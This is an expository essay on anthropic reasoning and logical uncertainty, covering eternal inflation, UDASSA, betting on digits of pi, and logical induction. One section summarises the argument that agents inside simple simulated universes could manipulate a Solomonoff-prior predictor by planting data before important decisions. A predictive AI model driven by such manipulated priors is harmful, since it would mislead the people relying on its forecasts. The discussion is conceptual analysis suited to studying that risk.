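*Eternal inflation near inflection points* (2025) gives a more optimistic assessment. It accepts that the problem isn't fully solved but says that most approaches lead to similar conclusions. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because cosmologists have discarded many of the measures that gave different answers, and some of the remaining ones are closely related. For example, a time cutoff based on light cones is equivalent to the causal patch with a particular starting point. The paper's stronger argument is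 that anyone who refuses to give more weight to regions with more volume would also have to give up a popular explanation of how inflation began, which is that even a very rare inflating region soon fills most of space.

Other critics deny that inflation is eternal. The argument about the field on a hill assumes that quantum fluctuations push the field up in some regions and down in others. According to *Breaking Eternal Inflation* (2025), this confuses quantum uncertainty, in which the field has no definite value, with random jumps between definite values. The argument fails unless something produces real jumps. Spontaneous collapse theories, which modify quantum mechanics so that systems settle into definite states at random, would produce them and could bring the problem back. *Addressing the so called quantum/classical "divide" in gravitational contexts* (2025) finds no solid argument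 for eternal inflation as things stand, and identifies a range of collapse theories in which inflation would end.

This criticism applies most directly to inflation driven by a rolling field. Freivogel's case for eternal inflation instead requires a false vacuum that decays more slowly than it expands, and some chance that the universe began with enough of it. String theory seems to allow an enormous number of false vacua, and he thinks it would take "a vast conspiracy" for all of them to decay too quickly. This argument is strong for anyone who accepts string theory's picture of many vacua, but no experiment has confirmed that picture.

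The physicists James Hartle and Mark Srednicki have challenged the assumption that we are typical observers. They judge a theory by whether our observation is likely to occur somewhere, not by whether most observers would make it. If a theory gives a result a probability ε in any one laboratory and there are L laboratories in the universe, the relevant probability is 1 − (1 − ε)ᴸ. If ε is one in a million and L is a billion, this is practically 1. In their paper on the proper-time measure, Bousso and colleagues reply that experiments could then never rule out a theory unless we knew how many other laboratories there were. That is a good reason to accept some form of typicality, but it leaves open which observers we should be typical of.

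Freivogel's use of the assumption is more controversial. He argues that eternal inflation produces infinitely many observations, so if it has any positive probability, we can ignore the possibility that the universe contains only finitely many. His argument is an infinite version of the presumptuous philosopher's, and in a footnote he gives the self-indication answer to a puzzle like the one about the machine and the coin. Someone who rejects that reasoning can keep an ordinary degree of confidence that the universe is finite, but will still need a measure for the possibility that it is infinite.

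## Weighting universes and observers by program length

In an infinite universe, a cutoff counts all the observers it includes equally, so the answer depends on which observers it includes. In the late 1990s Wei Dai proposed instead giving more weight to observers whom a short computer program can pick out. He made the proposal on everything-list, a mailing list about theories on which every possible universe exists. In *UD + ASSA* (2005), the cryptographer Hal Finney took up the idea and named it after its two parts, the universal distribution and the absolute self-selection assumption. Most people now write the name as UDASSA. The computer scientist Paul Christiano reached the same idea independently in *Anthropics in a Tegmark Multiverse* (2011) and credited Dai once he learned of the earlier version.

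### The universal distribution

A universal machine is a computer that can run any program. Suppose we feed one random bits, tossing a coin for each. The coin produces a given program of n bits with probability 2⁻ⁿ. The universal distribution gives a string x the probability that the machine prints it:

M(x) = the sum of 2^(−length of p) over all programs p that print x.

If one 10-bit program and two 12-bit programs print x, and no other program does, M(x) is 1/1,024 + 2/4,096, or about 0.0015. A description-length prior would count only the 10-bit program. The other programs matter here because each copy of an observer gives the machine another way to print the same experience.

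A string can encode anything someone could write down, including what a brain is doing. Finney divides conscious life into observer-moments, each too short for any perceptible change. Under the absolute self-selection assumption, you regard your present observer-moment as a random draw from all observer-moments in every possible universe, weighted by M.

In *possibilities for I and Q* (1998), Dai compared this with two rules that weight universes first. One gives every observer-moment the full weight of its universe, as self-indication does. The other divides the universe's weight equally among its observer-moments, which is closer to self-sampling. Neither works for a universe with infinitely many observer-moments. Dai also rejected the full-weight rule because "counting worlds" would dominate it. A program that prints 1, 2, 3 and so on forever is extremely short, and it eventually prints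 every pattern, including the one that encodes your present experience. *Re: consciousness based on information or computation?* (Finney, 1999) describes the worry that we should then conclude that such a program produces us.

### A universe and a place in it

UDASSA avoids this because the program has to single out your experience. Telling the counting program which number to print would take about as many bits as the number contains, which would be billions for a full record of a brain's activity.

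Finding you in an orderly universe should take far fewer bits. The observable universe contains about 3 × 10⁸³ brain-sized volumes, so specifying one takes only about 280 bits. Finney therefore suspects that most of your weight comes from programs with two parts. The first part generates a universe from its laws, and the second, the locator, finds you in it and prints your experience.

Suppose the first part takes 100 bits and the universe holds 2⁸⁰ observers, each of whom takes another 80 bits to locate. Each observer gets a weight of

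2⁻¹⁰⁰ × 2⁻⁸⁰ = 2⁻¹⁸⁰,

and all of them together get 2⁸⁰ × 2⁻¹⁸⁰ = 2⁻¹⁰⁰. That is the weight of the universe alone. Extra observers split it into smaller shares without adding to it, so the cost of an address works like a leverage penalty.

This changes the answer to the presumptuous philosopher problem. Theory T1 has about a trillion trillion observers, or 2⁸⁰, and T2 has about a trillion trillion trillion, or 2¹²⁰. If T2's laws also take 100 bits and each of its observers takes 120 bits to locate, its observers have a combined weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the same as T1's. The two theories then start with even odds, so the physicists should run their experiment.

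### Infinite universes and easy addresses

In *Re: reasoning under computational limitations* (1999), Dai points out that nobody can have an equal chance of being each of infinitely many observers. UDASSA doesn't require equal chances, because it gives less weight to observers with longer addresses, and most addresses in an infinite universe are very long.

In an endless row of numbered rooms with one person in each, the locator for a person must contain their room number in binary and mark where the number ends. One simple code puts a zero in front of the number for each binary digit after the first. Room 1 is then "1", room 2 is "010", and room 4 is "00100".

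| Rooms | Bits for each | Weight of each | Weight together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2–3 | 3 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| 4–7 | 5 | 1/32 | 1/8 |
| 8–15 | 7 | 1/128 | 1/16 |

The last column adds up to 1, so the infinite row has no more weight than a single person who needs no address. This is an advantage over self-indication, which makes an observer certain that the universe is infinite but gives no way to divide that certainty among the people in it.

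But the numbers it gives can be arbitrary. On this code, the probability that your room number is even is 25 per cent, because room 1 has half the weight. If we renumber the same rooms from 0 and still give the first room the shortest code, the probability becomes 75 per cent. The code settles the cosmologists' problem of order only by building an order into the machine.

Christiano thinks the same approach explains why you aren't a Boltzmann brain. Chance determines what each of these brains remembers, so a locator would have to pick out one with exactly your memories. Similarly, in a library of every possible book, a book's shelf number has to be about as long as its text. Ordinary observers have short addresses because they live in predictable surroundings. *Law without law* (2017), a physics paper that also starts from observers' states instead of a universe, includes Boltzmann brains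 and the measure problem among its motivations.

Giving more weight to observers with shorter addresses has awkward consequences. The wiki article *UDASSA* notes that people near a natural landmark will outweigh people farther away, and that your own weight will change as you move around. Carlsmith illustrates the problem with a bet. You wake once in room 1 and once in room 2, remembering nothing in between, and under his version of the code you are three times as likely to be in room 1. Someone offers you $30 if you are in room 1, provided you pay $70 if you are in room 2. The expected gain is 0.75 × $30 − 0.25 × $70 = $5, so you accept. But you will accept in both rooms and lose $40 every time the experiment runs. Carlsmith doesn't believe that a room number can make anyone three times as likely to be there, and it is hard to see why it would.

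### The unknown locator

Carlsmith's deeper objection is that we have almost no idea how the shortest program locates people. Nobody would seriously claim that it uses their room numbers, but the answers to familiar puzzles depend on the method it does use.

The machine creates one person if the coin lands heads and two if it lands tails. If locating each of these three possible people takes the same number of bits, tails has a probability of 2/3, as self-indication implies. But the program that locates a person might use one bit for the coin and, only if the coin landed tails, a second bit for the room. The three people then have weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, and tails has a probability of 1/2.

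The doomsday argument is just as unsettled. If the locator counts people from the first human, the 60-billionth person has the same address whether 200 billion or 200 trillion people will ever live, so an early birth rank is no evidence that humanity will end soon. If all addresses have the same length, just long enough to cover everybody, the larger population adds ten bits to each address and the full doomsday shift returns. In *Problems with the Universal Distribution*, Finney (2005) seems to assume something like equal-length addresses. He predicts that the people who will ever live won't vastly outnumber those alive today, and that aliens won't vastly outnumber humans.

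Finney also found a difficulty with quantum mechanics. According to the many-worlds interpretation, the universe splits into branches at every quantum event, so a locator has to specify the branch as well as the place, which makes it extremely long. A universe with only one branch doesn't shorten the total description if its program has to list every random outcome. The description would be shorter if a short formula generated the apparent randomness, but then a few bits from before the big bang would have determined everything since. Christiano hoped that the programs picking out each experience would match the probabilities of quantum mechanics. He was prepared to give up his version, at least tentatively, if they didn't.

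Even the program's division into a universe and a locator is a guess. One of Christiano's readers asked whether all of modern physics is implicit in the mental state of Socrates, or whether a smaller, different world would generate that state with a shorter program. Carlsmith wonders why the program would locate observers at all, when physics already supplies a short description of a quark.

We could respond by spreading our confidence over many possible locators. That would restore roughly equal chances among people in similar rooms, but we would be using our ordinary judgment to guess what the universal distribution implies, so those chances would depend little on the distribution itself.

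### Which machine, and what it leaves out

Program length depends on the machine. If machine B can imitate machine A after reading a 100-bit translator, the shortest program for any string is at most 100 bits longer on B than on A. B can therefore give a string less weight than A does by a factor of at most 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, which is more than enough to reverse the odds between T1 and T2. For any observer, someone could design a universal machine that prints that observer's experience after reading a single bit.

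The choice of machine matters less when we use the distribution to predict a long series of observations. A hypothesis that starts at a disadvantage of 10³⁰ to one needs only 100 bits of evidence to catch up. But copies of a person share all their evidence until something distinguishes them, so evidence can't correct the weights the machine gives them. Finney hoped mathematicians would one day find a uniquely natural machine, though he admitted this sounded unlikely. Christiano said he had no idea how to choose one.

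Whatever the machine, nobody can compute the weights exactly, because no general method can tell which programs will eventually print a given string and which never will. We can estimate a string's weight by running every program for longer and longer and adding each program's weight when it prints the string. The estimate can only rise, but we never know how far it is below the true weight. Finney at first considered such approximations good enough. He later worried that if the weights govern what we experience, our lives depend on a formula that no computer can evaluate.

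The distribution also excludes some universes. In *is induction unformalizable?* (2005), Dai imagines aliens selling a box that solves the halting problem: it determines whether any given program will ever stop. No computer can do this, so a believer in UDASSA gives the aliens' claim a probability of zero. However many tests the box passes, the believer has to attribute its success to luck or trickery.

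One reply on the list was that the box might work only for programs up to some length S, which is possible. Dai answered that UDASSA gives this a probability of about 2⁻ˢ. Even if the box has worked on every program of up to a million bits, someone who accepts UDASSA will give it only a 2⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of handling programs 100 bits longer. Dai tried replacing programs with descriptions in the language of set theory, but found that a still more powerful device would again get a probability of zero.

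Finney answered that anyone who accepts the distribution should conclude that the aliens are cheating. That is consistent, but it leaves the believer worse off than the listener who refused to believe the mugger under an open sky. The listener's prior was merely too small for a human being to overcome, whereas the believer's is zero, which no amount of evidence can raise.

### Thick computers

Suppose a computer two atoms thick is running a simulation of you. Someone splits it into two layers, each one atom thick, and both continue to run the same simulation. If there are now two of you, the split has doubled the amount of your experience, but it is hard to say at what moment, because the layers might have been able to run separately all along.

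Christiano argues that splitting the computer makes no difference under UDASSA. Before the split, two equally long addresses lead to your experience, one through the top layer and one through the bottom. Afterwards, each of the two computers has one address, so the total weight is the same. By this reasoning, though, the original computer always had twice the weight of a computer one atom thick.

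Finney (1999), in *Re: Qualia and the Galactic Loony Bin*, noted that this kind of approach breaks with the usual premise of computational theories of mind, that it doesn't matter what the computer is made of. In his 2005 list he extended the point to size and speed. If people ever run human minds on tiny, fast computers, we should be surprised to find that we are such minds, unless there are enough of them to make up for their lower weight.

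Dai used a thought experiment to object to UDASSA's treatment of the thick computer. You are running on the computer two atoms thick, and its owner will either move you to a thin one or toss a coin and switch you off if it lands tails. Both options halve your expected weight, so they are equally bad under UDASSA, even though you wouldn't notice the move and the coin toss might end your life.

A computer twice as thick counts double only if the locator works through individual atoms or points in space. A locator that searched for whole computers would find one before the split and two after it, which brings back the problem Christiano wanted to solve. His solution therefore relies on a feature of the shortest program that nobody has established. Dai had earlier raised a harder case in *consciousness based on information or computation?* (1999). He thought that two computers running the same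 mind independently should contribute twice as much experience as one, but asked whether this still holds if the second computer only copies the first one's state after every step.

### Agents who influence the distribution

Christiano later argued that intelligent agents could manipulate the universal distribution. When used for prediction, this distribution is often called the Solomonoff prior, after the mathematician Ray Solomonoff. To predict a camera's next reading, we consider every program that has printed the readings so far, weight each one by its length, and see what it prints next.

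Some very short programs run whole universes. Conway's Game of Life, for example, needs only a grid of cells and a few rules for switching them on and off. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* argues that many such programs will contain agents with preferences, and that these agents will have the motive and the means to influence the distribution. *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like* imagines a long-lived civilisation that spreads through its universe and discovers that its physics is extremely simple. Its members could infer that a predictor elsewhere gives their universe a high weight. They could then choose a place that a very short locator would read, reproduce our camera's data there, and change it just before someone makes an important decision.

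The agents' program would be shorter than the honest one, which has to find one camera among all the other things in our universe. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* describes their advantage as an "anthropic update". The agents know that someone is giving the data to a predictor of this kind, so they can ignore all data that isn't used this way.

Suppose, as an invented example, that our laws take 100 bits and the camera's address takes 280, for a total of 380. The agents' laws take 60 bits and the place where they write takes 20. If they divide their effort equally among 2²⁰⁰ important predictions, specifying one of them takes another 200 bits. Their total is then 280 bits, so their program has 2¹⁰⁰ times the weight of the honest one. With 2³⁵⁰ important predictions, their total would be 430 bits, and the honest program would have more weight.

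No one knows the real figures. A critic can also argue that if a short description picks out the important data, a program that simulates no agents could use the same description. That would remove much of the agents' advantage, but only if the description also helps to compute the data.

*Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* raises a different doubt, about whether this is an attack at all. If the universal distribution is a good guide to what to believe, and it implies that we may be in a simulation whose owners will interfere, then we should believe that too. The author eventually became less confident in this defence. One commenter suggests refusing to act on the altered predictions, since agents who foresee this have no reason to interfere, just as a blackmailer has no reason to threaten someone who never pays. Another replies that a decision theory needs a model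 of the situation before it can recommend refusing. If the model comes from the same distribution, the agents may already have influenced it.

### Degrees of reality or degrees of caring

Whether those agents have corrupted the weights depends on what the weights measure. Finney treats them as a feature of reality. In his view, only patterns of information exist, and "you are more likely to be a high measure information object." He concedes that this seems to imply that you could be a table or the number 3, and he restricts the comparison to patterns resembling human minds. On this reading, if most of the programs that print your experience do so through a simulation in a simpler universe, you are probably in that simulation.

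Alternatively, the weights could express how much someone cares about each observer-moment. Dai, who has considered both readings, points out that if the weights are preferences, they need not follow program length exactly, because human values may be complicated. Someone could then choose not to care about the thickness of a computer, or about what happens in universes that exist mainly to manipulate them.

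Dai uses a thought experiment in *against UD+ASSA, part 1* (2007) to explain why he left UDASSA. A mad scientist has uploaded you to a computer. He throws a ten-sided die, and if it lands on 0 he makes 90 more copies of you. You must guess whether it landed on 0, and he will support your family if you are right. Every copy gives the same answer. Of the 100 observer-moments across the ten outcomes, 91 occur after the die lands on 0, so the absolute self-selection assumption gives 0 a probability of 91 per cent. But guessing "not 0" gets your family supported in nine of the ten outcomes. Dai would guess "not 0" because he cares about the weight of the outcomes in which his family is supported, and the number of copies doesn't affect that weight.

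Finney replied that if the copies lived separate lives for a few days, you would find it almost irresistible to believe that you were in the larger group, but you would still guess "not 0" for your family's sake. Dai agreed, and asked what use the probability was if we were going to ignore it. Another participant pointed out that the answer changes if the prize is a selfish one, or if the scientist copies the family too. That supports Dai's conclusion, since the choice depends on what you want and whom it affects. Dai had been moving toward this view since *no need for anthropic reasoning* (2001), which imagines an oracle that finds every instance of itself about to answer the same question and chooses for all of them. He eventually gave up UDASSA for updateless decision theory.

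Christiano still used the weights, treating them as probabilities to which he could apply his ordinary preferences about what to experience. He concluded that having one copy of himself for certain is exactly as good as a coin toss between two copies and none. Backing yourself up would then be worthwhile only if it raised your expected weight.

Treating the weights as preferences avoids the claim that room 1 somehow attracts people, but it raises a moral objection. Carlsmith compares caring less about people with long addresses to caring less about people who don't wear green hats. If the people in rooms 1 and 100 are equally real and suffer equally, it seems wrong to give the person in room 1 a lollipop instead of saving the other person's arm.

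The same discount reduces the value of the future. Suppose a locator finds people by birth rank, using the code from the table. The 8 billion people alive today are among the 60 billion born so far, and locating each of the 8 billion takes 71 bits. Everyone born later, even if there are infinitely many, will together have only about five times the combined weight of people alive today. A more compact code for large numbers raises this to about 250 times. Bostrom's cautious estimate of 10¹⁶ future lives is more than a million times today's population, so under either code most of the astronomical stakes disappear.

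If the weights are degrees of reality, the discount is a fact about the future, though it depends on the choice of machine and locator. If they are degrees of caring, someone who thinks birth rank is morally irrelevant can reject the discount and weight future people equally. But equal weights won't give a finite total if the population is infinite.

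## Betting on a digit of pi that nobody has computed

The choice of machine mathematically determines UDASSA's weights, but nobody can compute them exactly, so anyone who uses them has to act on a guess about a mathematical fact. In 1967 the statistician Leonard Savage asked how a theory of rational choice could account for such guesses, using the example of someone who has to bet on a remote digit of pi. Savage's theory requires this person to compute the digit first, even if the computation costs more than the prize. He wanted a theory that allowed for such costs, but suspected that it would lead to paradox.

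### Why a coherent bettor must know the digit

Probability theory has a rule that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Let φ be the claim that the digit is a 7. Every statement implies a mathematical truth, and a mathematical falsehood implies every statement. So:

- If φ is true, "1 + 1 = 2" implies φ, and P(φ) ≥ P(1 + 1 = 2) = 1.
- If φ is false, φ implies "1 + 1 = 3", and P(φ) ≤ P(1 + 1 = 3) = 0.

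The rule therefore forbids a credence of one tenth, however hard the digit is to compute. In *Logical Induction* (2016), Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues use the first line of this proof to introduce the problem, which they trace back at least to the statistician I. J. Good in 1950.

Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti developed the main argument for keeping the rule, which is about bets. Suppose someone with credence p in a claim will buy or sell, for p dollars, a ticket that pays $1 if the claim is true. A person who is 60 per cent confident of rain tomorrow and also 60 per cent confident of no rain will pay $1.20 for the two tickets. Exactly one of them will pay $1, so she loses 20 cents whatever the weather. A set of bets like this, each acceptable on its own but certain to lose money together, is called a Dutch book. De Finetti proved that a bookmaker can make one against a person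 exactly when her credences break the rules of probability.

James Joyce's argument from accuracy reaches the same conclusion without involving money. If we measure inaccuracy by squared error, her two credences of 0.6 score 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52 in every possible case. Two credences of 0.5 would score 0.50, so they would always be more accurate.

Both arguments also rule out a credence of one tenth in φ. A person who buys the ticket for 10 cents loses 10 cents in every possible world if the digit isn't a 7, and a person who sells it for 10 cents loses 90 cents in every possible world if it is. But the bookmaker has to know the digit to choose the right side of the bet. The bettor could have found her mistake with the rain tickets by herself, whereas her loss on the pi ticket shows only that the bookmaker knows more mathematics.

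### Worlds that nobody has ruled out

The philosopher Ian Hacking pointed out in 1967 that these arguments depend on which worlds count as possible. Pettigrew (2020) develops Hacking's idea in *Logical ignorance and logical learning*. A world is personally possible for someone if neither her experience nor her reasoning has ruled it out. She is irrational only if some alternative would have been better in every world still possible for her. Until she computes the digit, these include worlds where it is a 7 and worlds where it isn't, so no bookmaker can make a Dutch book against a credence of one tenth that it is a 7.

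Coherence then becomes stricter as a person works things out. Pettigrew gives an example with three sentences A, B and C, where C is in fact the sentence "A or B":

| What she has worked out | Worlds left | What coherence requires |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about how the sentences are related | 8 | Any credences from 0 to 1 |
| C means "A or B" | 4 | C is at least as likely as A and as B, and no likelier than their sum |
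| A and B can't both be true | 3 | C is exactly as likely as A and B added together |

In the first row she may even give "A or B" less credence than A, because she hasn't noticed how they are connected.

Learning a logical fact then works like learning an empirical one. Suppose she has reached the second row and has credences of 1/4 in A, 2/3 in B and 3/4 in C. These correspond to weights of 2/12 on both A and B being true, 1/12 on A alone, 6/12 on B alone and 3/12 on neither. If a truth table shows her that A and B can't both be true, she removes the first weight and rescales the others to add up to 1. Her credence in A falls to 1/10, in B to 3/5 and in C to 7/10. The engineer with the dam updated in the same two steps, but in response to an alarm rather than through reasoning alone.

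Pettigrew also discusses the well-known problem of old evidence. When Einstein found that his equations predicted a slight shift in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory couldn't explain, astronomers already knew about the shift. If Einstein was already certain of it, how could it make him more confident in his equations? The usual answer is that he learned a logical fact, that the equations imply the shift. Ruling out the case where the equations are true and the shift isn't real would change nothing, because he already gave that case no credence. So he needs a separate credence in the implication, which a logically omniscient Einstein would have been certain of from the start.

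Pettigrew uses a theorem of Good's about the value of information to argue that this doesn't excuse people who never bother to think. Suppose a ticket costs 15 cents and pays $1 if the digit is a 7, and your credence that it is a 7 is one tenth. You would turn the ticket down. If you could compute the digit first, you would have a 10 per cent chance of finding a 7 and making 85 cents, so the computation is worth up to 8.5 cents to you. If it costs less than that, you should do it, and someone can fairly criticise you if you don't. A logic lecturer who doubts a simple tautology is irrational because she could check it with almost no effort, while a first-year student halfway through the truth table may not be. A being that could think without effort should know every logical truth, though it might still not know how a coin had landed.

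This partly provides the theory Savage wanted. However, estimating the value of a computation also takes computation. Here it took one multiplication, but a chess player deciding whether to analyse a move further may find that estimating the benefit is as hard as the analysis.

### Information that people have and can't use

In the 2026 blog post *Logical omniscience*, Schwarz doubts that extra possible worlds describe what goes wrong when people miss a consequence of what they know. He imagines making a chess move that lets his opponent force checkmate in two more moves. He knows where the opposing bishop can go, which replies he would then have, and what would follow each one, but he doesn't see the checkmate coming. He can't plausibly say what sort of world would make his move safe. It wouldn't be a world where the bishop is unable to move, for instance, because he never believed that.

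In his other example, he explains to his daughter why a number is divisible by 3 exactly when the sum of its digits is. The number 57 is five tens and a seven. Each ten is a nine and a one, so 57 equals 45 plus (5 + 7). Since 45 is divisible by 3, 57 is too if 5 + 7 is. She already knew every step, and the explanation only helped her put them together. Schwarz concludes that people in such cases have the information but lack access to it, and that a good theory would describe how they store and retrieve it.

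Philosophers have tried to model this by dividing the mind into fragments. In *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, Elga and Rayo (2021) describe a person as having a family of credence functions, each used for a particular kind of choice. As her attention shifts, new obvious logical information becomes available to her. Schwarz considers this more promising than impossible worlds but still too simple, because people can often combine two or three facts but fail with seven or eight. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* also distinguishes fragmentation from other accounts of limited access.

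Lack of access to information convincingly describes the chess mistake, which a friend could have pointed out in a minute, but it is a less convincing description of uncertainty about a remote digit of pi. In a sense, anybody who knows the definition of pi already has the information, but retrieving it could take longer than the age of the universe. Someone betting on the digit still has to name a price in the meantime, and neither Schwarz's diagnosis nor Hacking's repair determines what it should be. If every value of the digit is personally possible, a credence of 99 per cent that the digit is 7 is as coherent as a credence of 10 per cent.

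### The Statistician's Stooge

Good's device, the "Statistician's Stooge", does produce numerical probabilities. Points are scattered at random over a square with sides of length 1. A quarter circle of radius 1, centred on a corner, covers π/4 of the square, so about 78.5 per cent of the points land inside it. A statistician counts the points that land inside, but her assistant, the stooge, doesn't tell her what the shape is. She can therefore treat the chance of landing inside like the unknown bias of a coin and estimate it by ordinary methods. The stooge multiplies her estimate by four to get an estimate of pi, and converts her probabilities for the chance into probabilities for the digits of pi.

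With 10¹⁶ points, the estimate of pi has a standard error of about 0.000000016. Pi is 3.14159265…, more than twenty standard errors from the nearest number with a different sixth decimal. The statistician will therefore be more than 99.9 per cent sure that the sixth decimal is a 2, without anyone having calculated it from the definition.

Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2019), in *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)*, associate this method with a violation of the principle of total evidence, which requires people to use everything they know. The statistician's probability makes sense only while she doesn't know that she is estimating π/4. But a real person betting on pi has to fill both roles, and he can't hide from himself the fact that makes the points relevant. Once he takes it into account, coherence again requires certainty about the digit. The method also gives no reason to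 hide this fact rather than another.

Seidenfeld and colleagues propose accepting that the bettor is incoherent and measuring how incoherent she is. They use a rate of incoherence, an idea from 1999 that compares the loss a bookmaker can guarantee with the size of the bets. A simple version divides the guaranteed loss by the total amount that the tickets could pay. Suppose she buys ten $1 tickets, one for each possible value of the digit, at 20 cents each. Even without knowing the digit, she could work out that she will spend $2 and get back only $1. Her guaranteed loss is $1, so her rate of incoherence is $1/$10, or 10 per cent.

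At 10 cents each, the ten tickets break even, but a bookmaker who knows the digit can buy the winning $1 ticket from her and make 90 cents, a rate of 90 per cent whatever the digit is. Any other prices that add up to $1 put at least one ticket below 10 cents, and the rate is higher if that ticket wins. Equal prices therefore give the lowest worst-case rate of any prices that add up to $1. This is a reason to prefer one tenth to 99 per cent, but it takes no account of experience. It would apply equally if 7s had turned out to be rare among the digits computed so far.

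### A market in mathematical sentences

Logical induction, a theory developed by Garrabrant and his co-authors at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives experience a central role. Each day, a reasoner posts prices for shares in mathematical sentences. A share in sentence φ is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if false. A price of 30 cents on day n means the reasoner's credence in φ that day is 30 per cent, written Pₙ(φ) = 0.3.

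Meanwhile, a deductive process slowly proves theorems. For example, by day n it might have proved every theorem with a proof of at most n characters from the standard axioms of arithmetic. The reasoner aims to price sentences well long before this process reaches them.

The traders are computer programs that read each day's prices and place orders to buy or sell. If φ costs 40 cents and ψ costs 30 cents, an order to buy three shares of φ and sell two of ψ costs $1.20 − $0.60 = $0.60. The traders must be efficient, meaning that the time they take to compute their orders for day n grows no faster than some polynomial in n, such as n² or n⁵. They get more time each day, but not enough to check every possibility if the number of possibilities keeps doubling.

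Their orders must also vary continuously with prices. Garrabrant and colleagues explain why with a sentence that is true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents. Below that price, a share is worth $1 and everyone should buy it. At 50 cents or more, it is worthless and everyone should sell. A trader who switched abruptly from buying to selling would trade at every price, but one who buys gradually less as the price rises, and eventually sells, must pass through a price at which they do neither.

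The theorems proved by day n rule out some ways of assigning truth values to sentences. We work out what a trader's cash and shares would be worth under each of the remaining ones. In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) say that the trader exploits the market if, over time, these possible values have a lower limit but no upper limit, which means the trader risks a bounded loss for the prospect of an unbounded gain. A market that no efficient trader can exploit is a logical inductor.

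This relaxes the Dutch book standard. A reasoner may lose to a bookmaker who knows a digit of pi, but must not lose forever to a strategy that an efficient program could carry out.

### How the algorithm sets prices

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computer can run such a market. Their algorithm works through a list of all efficient traders and considers more of them each day. It gives each trader a budget and scales down orders that could lose more than that budget. It then merges the traders into a single "supertrader", in which those further down the list control less and less money.

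The algorithm next looks for prices at which the supertrader can't make a profit. This is easy with one sentence. Suppose the supertrader would buy 6 − 20p shares at a price of p dollars. It would buy two shares at 20 cents and sell two at 40 cents, so the algorithm sets the price at 30 cents, where it would do neither. If the supertrader wanted to buy at every price, the algorithm would set the price at $1, and the supertrader couldn't profit because a share is never worth more than that. With many sentences, a suitable set of prices still exists because the supertrader's trades change continuously with the prices.

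The algorithm finds these prices only approximately, so the supertrader can gain up to 1/2ⁿ dollars on day n. These gains total at most 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = $1. No trader on the list can exploit the market, because if one could, its part of the supertrader's money would eventually grow by more than $1.

### Buying cheap sevens

Suppose a trader thinks bets on 7 are underpriced. Garrabrant and colleagues use the example sentence "the nth digit of pi is a 7" and assume that late digits are hard to predict. But an efficient trader could compute the nth digit on day n, because the known methods take time polynomial in n. The problem is harder if the sentence for day n is about the 10ⁿth digit.

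The trader buys one share if the price is 8 cents or less, a shrinking fraction of a share as the price rises from 8 to 9 cents, and nothing at 9 cents or above. After each purchase, it waits for the deductive process to settle that digit before buying again. It therefore never has more than 9 cents at stake.

If one in ten of these digits is a 7, a hundred shares cost less than $9 and pay about $10. The trader could easily have lost money by then, since the number of 7s in a hundred digits often differs from ten by three or more. After 100,000 shares, it will have spent less than $9,000 and received about $10,000, probably to within a couple of hundred dollars. The trader exploits the market because its profits eventually grow without limit after limited early losses.

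This can't happen with a logical inductor, so it can offer such shares for 8 cents or less on only finitely many days. A trader who starts buying just below 9.9 cents rules out slightly higher prices in the same way, and traders who sell 7s when they are expensive rule out prices that are too high. The price must therefore approach 10 cents.

Nobody has proved that the digits of pi are as irregular as this argument requires. A tenth of the digits on which the trader buys must be 7s, not just a tenth of all the digits, and the trader uses the market's prices to choose when to buy. If those prices somehow reflected the actual digits, so that a bet on 7 was cheap only when the digit was something else, the trader would lose money and the low prices would be right.

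Bets in this example can also take a very long time to pay out. If a proof about the 10ⁿth digit takes about 10ⁿ characters, a bet placed on day 6 pays out on about day 1,000,000, and a bet placed on day 1,000,000 pays out around day 10 to the power of 1,000,000.

### What the market learns

Many other results follow from the same requirement. In the table, Γ stands for the axioms, and P∞ for the value that a sentence's price approaches in the long run.

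| Result | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Convergence | P∞(φ) = lim Pₙ(φ) exists | The price of every sentence settles down |
| Coherence in the limit | If φ implies ψ, then P∞(φ) ≤ P∞(ψ) | The final prices obey the rules of probability |
| Non-dogmatism | If Γ doesn't prove φ, then P∞(φ) < 1; if Γ doesn't refute φ, then P∞(φ) > 0 | Only proof or disproof leads to certainty |
| Learning theorems early | If every φₙ is a theorem, Pₙ(φₙ) → 1 | An efficient list of theorems gets high prices in good time |
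| Learning frequencies | If the φₙ look random and are true with frequency p, Pₙ(φₙ) → p | Prices match the rate at which similar claims are true |
| Universal induction | P∞(σ) ≥ C × M(σ) | The final prices give a string of bits σ at least a fixed fraction C of its weight in the universal distribution M |

The proofs generally describe a trader who would get rich if the result were false. If the price of a sentence kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, for instance, a trader could repeatedly buy at about 40 and sell at about 60. That would contradict the assumption that nobody can exploit the market, so the price must converge.

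The fourth result shows that a logical inductor can predict statements before its deductive process proves them. Suppose a slow program always prints 0, and for each input this can be proved from the axioms by running the program. A trader who notices the pattern can buy "the program prints 0 on input n" on day n, long before the program finishes. If such shares stayed cheap, that trader would make unlimited profits. So the market comes to price them near $1 before the program finishes, much as mathematicians come to trust a pattern before anybody has proved it.

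Logical inductors also form reasonable beliefs about their own beliefs. They learn to trust their future prices more than their current ones. In a sequence of sentences that are each true exactly when their own price is below 50 cents, the prices converge to 50 cents. The traders can't tell which side of 50 cents the exact price is on, so none can profit from the paradox.

The last row of the table bears on Dai's complaint that the universal distribution gives zero probability to a box that solves the halting problem. In the limit, a logical inductor gives positive probability to some sequences that no computer could produce, such as those that settle every question of arithmetic consistently with the standard axioms. The universal distribution gives those sequences no weight. This doesn't guarantee any particular credence in the aliens' box, but it shows that a computable process can approach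 beliefs broader than the universal distribution allows.

### What the theory leaves out

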